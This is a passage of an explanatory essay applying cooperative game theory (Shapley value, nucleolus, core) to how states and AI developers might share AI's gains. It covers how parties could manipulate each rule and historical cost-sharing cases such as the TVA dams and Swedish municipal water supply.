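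The same principle applies to risk. An AI disaster could harm people in countries that had no say in the technology and earned nothing from it. If imposing a risk on others for profit requires compensation, then developers owe something to everyone exposed. But money can't compensate people who die, and paying in advance could look like permission to be reckless. Supporters could reply that payment is a minimum, and that developers must also take precautions.

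### Common ownership of knowledge

The most popular argument in the current debate is that AI companies built their models from other people's work. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (June 2026), Sanders argued that the public should share in the wealth a public resource generates, and that AI's resource is the accumulated knowledge and creativity of mankind. In *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) similarly complain that companies have turned the unpaid work of Wikipedia's volunteers into proprietary models.

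Sanders compares this knowledge to oil, but a company that trains a model on a book doesn't use the book up. Nozick also argued that people who passively benefit from what others provide don't normally have to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies are not passive, since they collect and process public knowledge on an industrial scale to sell the result. Another objection is that the companies give something back. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) acknowledges that AI has produced many new mathematical results, but estimates that the people who built the commons can currently expect only a few billion dollars, mostly from one $1.5 billion settlement over books.

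The argument is reasonably strong, but it doesn't establish how much the companies should pay, or even that they should pay in money. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) uses it to support public access to AI, by analogy with libraries. The argument also doesn't support paying only Americans, as Sanders's fund would, because the knowledge came from all over the world. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) rejects the idea that the country where an AI company is based has the only legitimate claim to its profits. The Institute for the Future of Work's *US politics is busy debating public AI ownership* (2026) warns that Britain is in a more hazardous position than the United States.

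### Counting contributions differently

Some of these claims fit into the existing rules if the table of worths changes. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* proposes "data equity", a stake in AI companies for the people whose work trains the models. If A and B could earn only 70 without C's data, C's Shapley value would be 16.7, as in the earlier dispute over A and B's worth. But the developers already have copies of much of this data, so C can't withhold it. The figure of 70 is correct only if the law lets C withdraw its data, or if the parties agree to calculate as though it could.

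A right to refuse risk would change the result much more. If nobody could build transformative AI without the consent of everyone it endangers, every coalition except the grand coalition would be worth nothing. The Shapley value and the nucleolus would then give A, B and C 33.3 each. If D signed separately, each of the four would get 25, and D would have gone from null player to veto player without producing anything. But any one country could block a technology that would help all the others, or demand a high price for its consent.

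A right to compensation is more moderate. If A and B had to pay 10 for the risk they impose on C, the payment would work like the exit cost of 10 discussed earlier and raise C's Shapley value to 11.3.

Access to markets is a contribution that poorer countries could withhold today. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, suggest that India could use its position as OpenAI's second-largest market to demand better terms. In the running example, the 4 that C adds to A and B already includes C's customers, so counting market access would raise C's share only if 4 is an underestimate.

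### Changing the rule

Game theorists have also changed the rules. The last column of this table shows how far A and B would fall short of the 96 they could earn alone.

| Rule | A | B | C | Shortfall of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 56 | 36 | 8 | 4 |
| Weighted Shapley value, C counts double | 52.3 | 39 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Half Shapley value, half equal division | 44.7 | 34.7 | 20.7 | 16.7 |
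| Solidarity value | 40.9 | 34.2 | 24.9 | 20.9 |
| Equal division | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 29.3 |
| Constrained egalitarian solution | 48 | 48 | 4 | 0 |

The half-and-half mix is an example of an egalitarian Shapley value. If α is the part of the total that the parties divide equally, player *i* gets

α × v(N)/*n* + (1 − α) × φᵢ.

With α at one half and D as a fourth player, D gets 12.5. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues derive such mixes by weakening the null player condition. When a game is combined with a second one to which a player contributes nothing, they let that player's pay depend on the second game's total, but not on how the other players produce it. Together with symmetry, efficiency and a slightly stronger form of additivity, this condition leaves only mixes of the Shapley value and equal division. These requirements don't determine α, which could even be negative, so that null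 players would have to pay. Casajus and Huettner (2013), in *Null players, solidarity, and the egalitarian Shapley values*, rule out negative α by requiring that null players never lose when the total is positive or zero.

Dividing equally among players also differs from dividing equally among people. If C entered as ten countries, there would be twelve players, and C's share of the 50 that the parties divide equally would rise from 16.7 to 41.7. Dividing that 50 by population would avoid this.

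The solidarity value credits each member of a coalition with the average marginal contribution of its members. When all three parties are together, A adds 100, B adds 60 and C adds 4, so each gets credit for 54.7. Nowak and Radzik (1996), in *On convex combinations of two values*, call the Shapley value "rather severe" from a social point of view. They think the solidarity value suits players with friendly relations that the worths don't reflect, but is less suitable for purely economic problems. A and B might have such relations with a close ally, but they are harder to imagine between rival powers.

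Weighted Shapley values are of limited use here because a larger weight doesn't always bring a larger share. They divide the joint product of each group in proportion to weights, which could represent population or need. In the running example, raising C's weight gives it more of the gains but also more of the −36 that arises because A can't run both partnerships at full strength. C gets 8.7 if it has twice the weight of each of the others, A and B, but only 6.4 if it has ten times their weight. D gets nothing at any weight, because it adds nothing to any group.

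Dutta and Ray (1989), in *A Concept of Egalitarianism Under Participation Constraints*, consider people who believe in equality but act selfishly, and who would therefore choose the most equal division that no group would reject. Any group that left would have to follow the same principle, so A and B would split their 96 equally. A and B therefore get 48 each and C gets 4, which is the most equal division in the core.

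Their solution doesn't always exist. In the earlier example with one supplier and two interchangeable developers, a pair that left would get 50 each, so the supplier must get more than 50 to stay. Giving it 51 is possible, but 50.5 would be more equal, and 50.1 more equal still, so no division is the most equal.

Dutta and Ray's solution works better for shared costs. In an example from the same paper, three countries with 7, 5 and 2 to spend could fund a public good that costs 9 and benefits them equally. Under the Shapley value, each would pay 3, which is more than the poorest has. Under Dutta and Ray's solution, they would pay 5, 3 and 1. But the richest would pay only 5 even if it had 700, because if charged more it could leave and fund a smaller project by itself.

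### Dividing first and redistributing afterwards

The parties could also keep the Shapley value and tax the result. Casajus (2015), in *Monotonic redistribution of performance-based allocations*, sets three conditions: redistribution wastes nothing, people who contribute the same end up with the same, and nobody loses if neither their own contribution nor the total falls. In any society with more than two members, only a flat tax with equal sharing of the revenue meets all three. At a rate of 50%, A pays 28 of its 56 and gets back 16.7, which leaves it with 44.7. This is the same as the half-and-half mix, so the two methods differ only in who carries them out. A government can tax a company that never agreed to share, but no authority can tax A and B on behalf of C. Casajus's conditions don't determine the tax rate, so they give no reason to prefer 50% to 10%.

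Redistribution can also take need into account. Suppose A and B each have 10% of the world's unmet needs and C has 80%. Dividing half of the gains by the Shapley value and half by need would give A 33, B 23 and C 44. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero (2025), in *Proportional redistribution*, weaken the null player condition so that a party gets nothing only if it has neither income nor needs. Compromises like this one fail another of their conditions, that applying the rule a second time should change nothing. If the parties treated the first result as their new incomes, C would get 62 in the second round, so they would have to agree in advance to redistribute only once.

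In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning object to relying on redistribution. A promise to donate windfall profits would take effect only once a company was extremely rich, and by then the company might be powerful enough to ignore it. They would rather spread computing power, skills and ownership before the gains arrive.

### What poorer countries ask for

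Advocates for poorer countries make similar demands, and some of them reject the term "benefit sharing". Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that "sharing" can imply dependence on the giver, and that "benefits" hides how much of the profit came from extracting other countries' resources. They add that in global health, poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research but have usually not received the resulting products, such as those for pandemics. According to Wiaterek and Snoeij, these countries want control over AI and the ability to develop their own AI economies. Jacobin's *AI Is a Product of Humanity. Humanity Should Own AI* (2026) also calls for both control over the technology and a share of the profits.

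The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) called for measures ahead of the February 2026 AI summit in India, including credits for computing power, open models and datasets in more languages, training for officials and developers, and patent pools like those that widened access to medicines. It also proposed that poorer countries lead a review of AI's local benefits and harms. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines money, technology transfer and training with measures to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

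The running example shows why C might prefer capacity to cash. Suppose C learns to train models well enough to earn 30 with B, while all other worths stay the same. The Shapley value then gives A 46, B 41 and C 13. Helping C build this capacity lowers A's share by 10, whereas A could raise C's share from 8 to 13 by paying C 5. A would therefore rather pay cash, but C might want the capacity because it would also strengthen C in later negotiations. C's maximum in the core would still be 4.

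A say in decisions is harder to include, because the theory assigns each party only an amount of money. Two agreements that both pay C 13 are identical in the model, even if C can veto a dangerous release under one and has no vote under the other.

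## How parties could manipulate each rule

The rest of the world (C) and the chip-making bloc (B) would both get more under the Shapley value if C learned to train models well enough to earn 30 with B. They would get the same increase by persuading an arbiter that they could earn 30 together, even if they could earn nothing. The money would come entirely from the leading developer and its home state (A).

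### Claims about groups that never form

| What the arbiter believes B and C can earn | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, 0 | 56 | 36 | 8 |
| Shapley value, 30 | 46 | 41 | 13 |
| Nucleolus, 0 | 68 | 30 | 2 |
| Nucleolus, 30 | 54 | 44 | 2 |

Under the nucleolus, the lie would reduce A's share even more, and B would get the entire benefit, so C would have no reason to support B's story unless B paid C. Under the core, the lie would lower A's maximum share from 100 to 70.

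*Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, by Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, studies groups that form on the internet, where nobody can check who is who. It assumes that a player can hide a skill but can't claim one it lacks, because the others would find out when they asked it to use that skill. This is reasonable for what B brings to the full agreement, since B has to deliver the chips it promises. But if the agreement succeeds, nobody finds out what B and C could have earned without A.

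A and B can exaggerate too. If they claimed they could earn 100 without C, rather than 96, C would get 6.7 under the Shapley value and nothing under the nucleolus. Honest forecasts of these worths differ widely, so an arbiter would find it hard to tell a lie from an optimistic estimate.

One safeguard is to count only what the parties have demonstrated. B and C might have to train a smaller model together, for example, and let A's engineers examine it. A has the expertise and the motive to expose a false claim by B and C, but C may lack the expertise to challenge one by A and B. Requiring demonstrations also gives every party a reason to build things mainly to show that it can.

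### Spending on alternatives

Suppose A builds its own chip factories. They are worse than B's, but they let A earn 30 alone, while all other worths stay the same. The Shapley value then gives A 66, B 31 and C 3. A would be willing to spend up to 10 on the factories, even though the three parties together still earn only 100 and may never use the factories.

Under the Shapley value, A gets a third of any increase in its solo worth because it arrives first in a third of the orders. If A built a factory that nobody needs but that raised its solo worth by 30, it would gain 10. It would gain the same amount from a discovery that added 30 to what all three earn together, although B and C would then gain 10 each as well. This is a drawback of strong monotonicity, the main argument for the rule, because it makes a player's pay rise with its contributions to all coalitions, including those that never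 form.

The nucleolus doesn't change in this case, because A's complaint about its own payment is too small to affect the result unless A could earn more than 38 alone. But this kind of spending can raise a party's payment under the nucleolus too. If B built a model programme that could earn 30, with or without C, its payment would rise from 30 to 45 under the nucleolus and from 36 to 51 under the Shapley value.

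Under the Shapley value, A gains 10 from its factories and B gains 15 from its model programme, whatever the other does. If each project costs 9, both will go ahead, and the division becomes 51 for A, 46 for B and 3 for C. After paying for the projects, A and B have 79 between them instead of 92, and C has lost 5 without doing anything.

Duplicate national chip or model programmes may be partly wasteful in this way. They also have other purposes, such as protecting a country if its suppliers cut it off, and competition between them could lower prices. A Chinese laboratory reportedly built a prototype EUV machine, which might serve all of these purposes and also improve China's bargaining position.

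In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore use the Shapley value to predict how parties will divide what they earn, and ask who should own the assets so that the parties have the best reasons to invest beforehand. Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Hart, Nobel Laureate* (2016) summarises their example of a voyage that needs a tycoon and a boat owner, while the chef is less essential. One of the two essential people should own the boat, so that nobody inessential can block the voyage.

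Changing who owns a data centre can also improve investment without changing the division rule. Suppose C could spend 40 preparing medical records that would earn 100 with A's models in a particular data centre. If B owns the data centre, all three parties are indispensable and C gets 33.3, so it won't prepare the records. If A owns it, C shares only with A and gets 50, so the work is worthwhile. Hart and Holmstrom (2002) point to later models in which taking assets away from someone improves that person's incentives, for example by discouraging efforts to capture a larger share.

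The parties could also calculate the worths as of the day they sign and ignore any alternatives they build later. This would remove the reward for building unnecessary factories after that date, but it would also stop a party's share from rising when it made a useful discovery. If everybody knew the date in advance, they would hurry to build before it.

### Mergers and exclusive deals

A and B could agree to bargain as one party. Their Shapley value would then be the 96 they can earn without C plus half of the 4 that C adds, and C's would fall from 8 to 2. This table shows what each pair gets in total.

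| Pair | Shapley value, separate | Shapley value, merged | Nucleolus, separate | Nucleolus, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 92 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| A and C | 64 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| B and C | 44 | 50 | 32 | 50 |

The nucleolus removes two of the three incentives to manipulate, but it greatly strengthens the third, which is for B and C to merge. B and C are weak under the nucleolus because A can bargain with each of them separately, and A can no longer do that once they merge.

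Under the Shapley value, every pair gains 6 by merging. Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, explains that merging is profitable if the presence of other players reduces the two parties' complementarity, which is how much more they add together than separately, and unprofitable if it increases it. Without C, A and B add 96 more together than separately. If C is already present, A alone would add 40, B alone nothing, and the two together 100, so the difference is only 60. Their complementarity falls by 36, and they gain a sixth of that by merging. The reduction is also 36 for the other two pairs.

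Segal also divides a merger into two simpler contracts. Under an exclusive contract, B could forbid C to work with anyone else but couldn't use C's resources. A and C could then no longer earn 40 without B, so the joint Shapley value of B and C would rise from 44 to 50.7. Under an inclusive contract, B could use C's resources but couldn't keep them from others. A and B could then earn the full 100 without C's agreement, so the joint Shapley value of B and C would fall from 44 to 43.3. The gain of 6.7 minus the loss of 0.7 equals the 6 that B and C gain by merging.

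So B and C would do better with an exclusive contract than with a merger. C's payment would fall to 1.3, but B would get 49.3 and could compensate C. Under the nucleolus, their joint payment would rise from 32 to 51. To prevent this, an arbiter could calculate each coalition's worth as though exclusive contracts didn't exist, but only if the parties disclosed the contracts.

Another possible safeguard is the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's marginal contributions over all the groups it could join, counting each group equally. In *Collusion Properties of Values*, Haller (1994) proves that two players can't change their joint Banzhaf value by letting one act for both. In the running example, the Banzhaf value gives A 59, B 39 and C 11, so A and B get a combined 98 whether or not they merge. But these payments add up to 109, and there is only 100 to divide. If the parties scaled the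 payments down to fit, A and B would get a combined 89.9 separately but 98 merged, so they would again have a reason to merge.

### When a bloc hurts its own members

Merging can leave parties worse off. Haller finds voting games with unequal votes in which two players lower their joint Shapley value by letting one act for both. *Losses Due to Merger* (Cave, 1980) shows that in a simple bargaining model where everyone has to consent, any group short of the whole loses by merging. If ten countries must all sign an agreement, the Shapley value gives five of them half of the gains if they stay separate but only a sixth if they form a bloc, because the bloc has one veto instead of five. Poorer countries would then do better to keep separate seats, whereas under the core they do better to unite if they are easy to replace.

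Merging can also cause losses in markets. *Vertical Syndication-Proof Competitive Prices in Multilateral Markets*, by Tejada and Álvarez-Mozos, cites a 1974 finding by Andrew Postlewaite and Robert Rosenthal that in some markets, if all the sellers merge, their best core division is no better for them than their worst one before the merger.

Suppose three manufacturers have 50,000 chips each, and two developers could each use 100,000. Every thousand chips in use earns 1, so the total is 150. Chips are scarce, and the only core division gives the manufacturers all 150. If the manufacturers merge, the core also includes divisions that give them as little as 50, with 50 for each developer. Before the merger, two manufacturers could leave with one developer and earn 100, and the third could leave with the other developer and earn 50. These threats kept the developers' shares at zero, and the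 merged manufacturer can't make both at once.

The nucleolus would cut the manufacturers' joint payment from 150 to 100. *Disadvantageous syndicates and stable cartels* (Patrick Legros, 1987) shows that whether a merger hurts its members under the nucleolus depends on how scarce their product is. For example, when one supplier faces two interchangeable developers, the developers are on the crowded side of the market, and merging raises their joint payment from 0 to 50. The paper also shows that if the two sides are out of balance, a bloc is stable only if it benefits its members, because otherwise some group would want to leave or join it.

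Tejada and Álvarez-Mozos study markets in which each buyer needs one unit of each of several products, such as a processor, memory and packaging. They find that the nucleolus gives sellers of different products no reason to merge or split. Under mild assumptions, no set of competitive prices can also remove the incentive for sellers of the same product to merge. Under a rule that gives a chip designer no reason to buy a packaging company, two chip designers could therefore still gain by merging.

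### Splitting into several parties

A party can also split itself into two parties for the negotiations. Suppose A lists its developer and government separately, or B does the same with its chip designers and factories, and neither half can do anything useful without the other.

| Who splits | Shapley value before | Shapley value after | Nucleolus before | Nucleolus after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56 | 72.7 | 68 | 68 |
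| B | 36 | 46 | 30 | 40 |

Yokoo and colleagues prove that no rule can at once pay out the whole total, treat identical players equally and give nobody a reason to use false names. Their proof uses the same arithmetic as the earlier partnership between A and B, in which A got half as one player and two thirds by posing as two.

*Merging and splitting in cooperative games* (Knudsen and Østerdal, 2005) proves that no rule that ignores the players' names can prevent both profitable mergers and profitable splits. For example, three parties could earn 6 together. The first two could each earn 1 alone and 4 as a pair, and the third could earn 2 alone or 3 with either of the others.

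If the first two parties merge, a party that can earn 4 faces one that can earn 2. The same situation would arise if there were three identical parties, each able to earn 2 alone, and two of them merged. Three identical parties would split the total of 6 equally, so the merged party must get 4, and its two members must get 2 each in the original game. If the second and third parties merge instead, a party that can earn 3 faces one that can earn 1. That situation would also arise if there were four identical parties, each able to earn 1 alone, and three of them merged. Four identical parties would get 1.5 each, so the first party must get 1.5. It can't get both 2 and 1.5, so no such rule exists.

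This example is convex, so the result holds even in games where the Shapley value lies in the core. Knudsen and Østerdal also show that Dutta and Ray's solution never rewards mergers in convex games. The running example isn't convex, but the most equal division in its core, 48 each for A and B and 4 for C, doesn't reward mergers either. For example, B and C would get 50 if they merged, instead of 52 separately. But A could raise its share from 48 to 64 by splitting in two.

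One remedy is to pay for assets rather than parties. The parties would list every factory, data centre and dataset, calculate a payment for each, and pay it to the asset's owner. How the owners grouped themselves would then not affect their payments. Yokoo and colleagues point out that owners could still gain by hiding assets. Suppose B has two chip plants, either of which could supply everything A needs to earn 100. The Shapley value gives each plant 16.7, so B gets 33.3. If B conceals one plant, the other looks indispensable and B gets 50. Under the nucleolus, hiding a plant would raise B's payment from nothing to 50.

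Yokoo and colleagues therefore propose the anonymity-proof core, which pays for assets according to a core division and gives no party a reason to hide an asset. In the two-plant example, it does this by paying B nothing, however many plants B reveals. For some games no such division exists. Ohta, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2006), in *A Compact Representation Scheme for Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, develop a similar version of the nucleolus that always exists and is unique. Whoever applies the anonymity-proof core must also know what every combination of assets could earn, which requires an even longer table than the one for parties.

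False names would be less of a problem in AI than on the internet, because everybody knows which states and major companies exist. A treaty could list its signatories and rule out recalculating shares when one of them reorganised. But the sides would first argue about whether to count a government and its companies as one party or several. An asset list could lead to the same argument, over whether to count a factory as one asset or each of its machines separately.

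### Lobbying for a rule

A party could argue for a different formula instead of disputing the numbers. In the running example, A would prefer the nucleolus, which pays it 68. B would prefer the most equal division in the core, which pays it 48, and C would prefer equal thirds. Each could give a respectable reason. A could stress stability, B could say that equally necessary partners deserve equal pay, and C could say that all three parties have equal standing.

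If the parties voted between the Shapley value and each of these three divisions, the Shapley value would win each vote two to one. But B and C could then propose a weighted Shapley value that counts C double, which would give B 39 instead of 36 and C 8.7 instead of 8. They would outvote A, and A could respond with an offer that one of them preferred. A vote on the rule can therefore be as unstable as the game with three equal blocs. A could also refuse to take part in a vote it expected to lose, because the others can earn nothing without it.

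Agreeing on a rule before anybody knows the numbers would make lobbying harder. When only the total grows, A gains under the Shapley value but not, at first, under the nucleolus. A prefers the nucleolus if the total is below 136 and the Shapley value if it is above, while B and C prefer the opposite. At exactly 136, both rules give A, B and C 68, 48 and 20 respectively. A party that was very unsure about the total wouldn't know which rule to lobby for, and might choose the one that seemed fairest. Agreeing early would work better for choosing between the Shapley value and the nucleolus than for choosing between either of them and equal thirds, because A already knows that it would do badly under equal thirds.

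### Bargaining without an arbiter

Mechanism design, the study of procedures that lead self-interested players to a chosen result, can remove the need for an arbiter who knows the worths. In *Bidding for the Surplus*, Perez-Castrillo and Wettstein describe a procedure in which players first bid for the right to propose a division. Each player names an amount it will pay each of the others if it wins. A player's net bid is the total it offers the others minus the total they offer it, and the highest net bid wins. The winner pays its bids and then makes each of the others a further offer. As in Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, the proposer keeps the rest if everyone accepts and drops out if anyone refuses.

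In the running example, the players would bid and offer as follows. A negative bid means that the winner receives money.

| Winner | Bids | Further offers | What the winner ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 to B, 8 to C | 0 to B, 0 to C | 100 − 44 = 56 |
| B | 36 to A, −12 to C | 20 to A, 20 to C | 60 − 24 = 36 |
| C | 8 to A, −12 to B | 48 to A, 48 to B | 4 + 4 = 8 |

Each bid equals what the recipient gains from the bidder's participation, and each further offer is what the recipient would get if the bidder dropped out. All the net bids are zero, so any of the three could win, but each gets its Shapley value whoever wins. *Bidding for the surplus* proves that players always get their Shapley values if they reason correctly at every stage and each adds at least its solo worth to any group it joins.

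There are also procedures for reaching the core. In one that Serrano describes, a randomly chosen broker names a price for what each player owns, and the prices must add up to the total. The others can sell at these prices or buy from the broker. The broker always chooses the core prices that suit it best. In the running example, A would get 100 as broker, B would get 60 and C would get 4. The outcome would be stable but would depend heavily on who was chosen as broker.

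An arbiter can run the bidding procedure without knowing what any coalition is worth, but the players need to know what every coalition is worth. If A knows that B and C can earn nothing without A, their claim that they can earn 30 has no effect. If A isn't sure, the claim might persuade A to offer more, as it might have persuaded an arbiter. The procedure is therefore useful when the parties understand one another's positions better than any outsider does. This may be true of rival developers but is less likely between states that keep their AI programmes secret.

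Private costs cause another problem. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that divides a fixed budget among people who may contribute, for example, datasets. Each contributor knows its own cost, but the platform doesn't. If the platform pays in proportion to Shapley values, there may be no stable group of contributors, meaning one that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. If it pays each contributor only for what the group would lose without that contributor, a stable group exists whenever each contribution adds less to a larger group than to a smaller one and costs less than the whole budget.

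For example, suppose two datasets are worth 80 each alone and 100 together. Each costs 30 to prepare, and the budget is 100. Under Shapley payments each owner would get 50, so both would contribute, spending 30 on a second dataset that adds only 20. Under the other rule, the second owner would get only 20, less than the cost of preparing the data, and would stay out. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that when every cost is a small part of the budget, this rule secures roughly half of the greatest value the budget could buy. No rule that ignores costs and makes no random choices can guarantee more than half. These results apply better to a fund that pays many small data providers than to a treaty among a few powerful states.

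Even if the players in the bidding procedure knew every coalition's worth, they would reach the Shapley value of the game as it stood when bidding began. A would still gain 10 by building its factories beforehand, and any two parties would still gain 6 by merging.

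## Cost sharing in practice, from water supply to AI royalties

To apply the Shapley value or the nucleolus, an arbiter needs to know what every group could do by itself. Engineers who plan a dam or a pipeline can often estimate this, so much of the practical experience with these rules comes from sharing costs. A division of the cost is in the core if no group pays more than it would cost to build for that group alone.

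### Dams on the Tennessee River

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which Congress created in 1933, built dams that improved navigation, controlled floods and generated electricity. According to *Tennessee Valley Authority Program*, an account of the project's costs and benefits, the founding Act required the TVA itself to decide how much of the cost belonged to each purpose. The President approved its allocations, and the Federal Power Commission later reviewed them.

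In a 1942 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, J. S. Ransmeier argued that no purpose or group of purposes should be charged more than the cost of serving it at a separate site. Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, points out that these limits are the conditions for the core, which game theorists defined about a decade later.

In Young's figures, based on TVA data, a system for navigation alone would cost $163.5 million, one for flood control alone $140.8 million and one for power alone $250.1 million, a total of $554.4 million. One system for all three would cost $412.6 million. A system for two purposes would cost $301.6 million for navigation and flood control, $378.8 million for navigation and power, and $367.4 million for flood control and power.

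The core prevents one purpose of a dam from subsidising another. This reason for using it holds even though the usual one, the threat to leave, doesn't apply to navigation and power. If those two were charged $390 million together, flood control would be charged the other $22.6 million, although including it adds $33.8 million to the cost. A group is charged more than it would pay alone exactly when the remaining purposes are charged less than the cost they add, so testing for either is equivalent.

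The TVA said that it relied on judgment rather than any one formula. Ransmeier was scornful of this and, as Young reports, concluded that the TVA had used a formula and rounded the results. For the projects in operation in mid-1945, the formula gave navigation 30.16% of the joint costs, flood control 29.53% and power 40.31%, and the TVA used 30%, 30% and 40%.

A refined version, the separable costs–remaining benefits method, became the standard among American water agencies, which agreed in 1954 to prefer it. Each purpose pays its separable cost, which is what it adds to the cost of serving all the others. Its remaining benefit is the cost of serving it alone, or the benefit it brings if that is smaller, minus its separable cost. The purposes then share the rest of the bill in proportion to their remaining benefits. If sᵢ is the separable cost of purpose i, rᵢ its remaining benefit and c(N)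 the total cost, purpose i pays

sᵢ + (rᵢ / Σ rⱼ) × (c(N) − Σ sⱼ).

Navigation adds $45.2 million to the total cost and has 32.5% of the remaining benefits. It therefore pays 45.2 + 0.325 × 222.6, or about $117.5 million. The table compares this method with the other rules on the same data.

| Millions of dollars | Navigation | Flood control | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost alone | 163.5 | 140.8 | 250.1 |
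| Separable cost | 45.2 | 33.8 | 111.0 |
| Separable costs–remaining benefits | 117.5 | 99.2 | 196.0 |
| Shapley value | 117.8 | 100.8 | 194.0 |
| Nucleolus | 116.2 | 93.5 | 202.8 |

All three divisions are in the core, and they differ by at most $9 million for any purpose. This is because the full system saves $142 million, while no pair of purposes could save more than $35 million. *Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects* (1943) adds that even a large change in how the TVA split its joint costs had a much smaller effect on each purpose's share of the total cost.

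The choice of rule matters more when cooperation saves less. Young supposes that the total cost rises to $515 million while the alternatives cost the same as before. The Shapley value then charges navigation and power together $1.3 million more than a system for only those two would cost, so the allocation is no longer in the core.

Philip Straffin and James Heaney showed in 1981 that the engineers' method divides the savings in proportion to what each purpose adds to them. In the example with a leading developer and its home state (A), the chip-making bloc (B) and the rest of the world (C), the method would give A 61, B 36.6 and C 2.4. It requires only the total, what each party could do alone, and what the others could do without that party. For thirty states, it therefore uses 61 figures instead of a billion, but it ignores most of the groups that might leave.

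### Water for southern Sweden

In the 1940s, several municipalities in the Skåne region of southern Sweden realised that local water might not be enough, and formed a company to plan their supply. In the late 1960s the company began to design an 80-kilometre tunnel from a lake outside the region. The tunnel would be more viable if more municipalities joined, and whether they joined depended on what they would have to pay.

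Young and colleagues studied the problem as part of a project with the Swedish Environmental Protection Board and the University of Lund. The tunnel wouldn't be ready until the late 1980s, so they designed a system that used conventional sources to meet the growth in demand forecast for 1970 to 1980. The 18 municipalities could form 262,143 coalitions, too many to estimate the cost of each. They therefore combined the municipalities into six groups, based on geography and existing pipes, and estimated costs for the 63 possible coalitions of those groups. If each group built its own system, the total cost would be 108.61 million kronor, compared with 83.82 million for a joint system.

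The table shows what each group would pay in millions of kronor. The groups are named after their main towns, and the letters come from the study.

| Method | Malmö (M) | Helsingborg (H) | Ängelholm (A) | Lund (L) | Trelleborg (T) | Kävlinge (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost alone | 20.81 | 17.08 | 21.95 | 15.88 | 21.98 | 10.91 |
| By population | 34.22 | 21.00 | 10.13 | 8.22 | 7.07 | 3.19 |
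| By demand | 28.48 | 16.01 | 13.07 | 6.87 | 12.08 | 7.30 |
| Separable costs–remaining benefits | 16.66 | 13.28 | 19.54 | 10.90 | 17.82 | 5.62 |
| Shapley value | 16.94 | 10.71 | 20.01 | 10.37 | 19.18 | 6.61 |
| Nucleolus | 18.32 | 12.06 | 20.35 | 8.61 | 19.49 | 5.00 |
| Per-capita nucleolus | 18.54 | 12.52 | 20.03 | 9.07 | 19.71 | 3.94 |
| Proportional nucleolus | 18.82 | 12.46 | 20.36 | 8.67 | 19.99 | 3.52 |

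Dividing the cost by population would charge the Malmö group 13.41 million more than it would pay alone. It would also overcharge Helsingborg, while Ängelholm and Trelleborg would pay less than the cost of including them. Malmö and Helsingborg have many residents, but they also own the two main water systems, which a division by population ignores. Helsingborg's system has more spare capacity than Malmö's, which makes it the more valuable partner. Lund is close to both sources but owns neither, so it has a strong reason to join.

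The Shapley value charges every group less than it would pay alone, but it isn't in the core, because Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund would together pay 27.69 million, which is 0.43 million more than the 27.26 million it would cost them to supply themselves. The engineers' method charges the same three groups even more, 29.80 million. That method takes account of what each group adds to the total cost, but not of what three neighbouring groups would pay to supply themselves.

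All three versions of the nucleolus are in the core. But Young and colleagues calculate that if the joint system cost 4 million more than planned, the nucleolus would cut Kävlinge's bill from 5.00 to 4.51 million, and the other five groups would together pay about 4.5 million more. The engineers' method would also cut Kävlinge's bill, by 0.16 million. Both cuts are examples of the failure of monotonicity described earlier. Under the Shapley value, each group would pay 0.67 million more. An overrun was a real possibility, because costs on the tunnel were already well above the forecast.

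For the actual project, the municipalities had chosen to divide the cost by population rather than by any of these calculations. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1981), in *Sharing Costs Fairly*, don't find this surprising, because the more elaborate methods depend on demand forecasts that may be unreliable. Lund's current population, for example, is harder to dispute than the amount of water it will need in ten years. They prefer the proportional nucleolus in this case but accept that population or use may sometimes be a better basis in practice.

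The costs in the table are for a hypothetical system, not the tunnel, and Malmö's alternatives to the tunnel may have been more expensive, so the table doesn't show that Malmö knowingly accepted a bad deal. By the early 1980s, higher costs and slower growth in demand had raised doubts about the population formula. The case shows that parties may prefer to divide costs by a number they can all check, but not that such an agreement will last when the alternatives improve. Swedish water planners also played the cost-sharing problem as a bargaining game.

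### Runways and telephone lines

The length and strength of a runway, and so most of its cost, depend on the largest aircraft that will use it. Two airport economists, M. J. Baker in 1965 and G. F. Thompson in 1971, proposed a rule for sharing this cost. The rule divides the cost of a runway for the smallest aircraft equally among all landings. It then divides the cost of the first extension equally among all landings by larger aircraft, and so on. *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems* (Tijs and Driessen, 1986) cites a 1973 proof by Stephen Littlechild and Guillermo Owen that this rule gives the Shapley value.

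This follows from Shapley's conditions. Each runway extension is a separate game. Aircraft that don't need it are null players and pay nothing, while those that need it are interchangeable and split its cost equally. By additivity, an aircraft's total charge is the sum of its charges for each extension.

Young gives figures for Birmingham airport in 1968–69, when eleven types of aircraft made 13,572 landings. The table includes five of these types. The last column shows the charges under a rule that Tijs and Driessen propose, which here makes each charge proportional to the cost of a runway for that aircraft.

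| Aircraft | Landings | Annual cost of a runway for this type | Charge per landing, Shapley value | Charge per landing, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fokker Friendship | 42 | £65,899 | £4.86 | £6.81 |
| Viscount | 9,555 | £76,725 | £5.66 | £7.93 |
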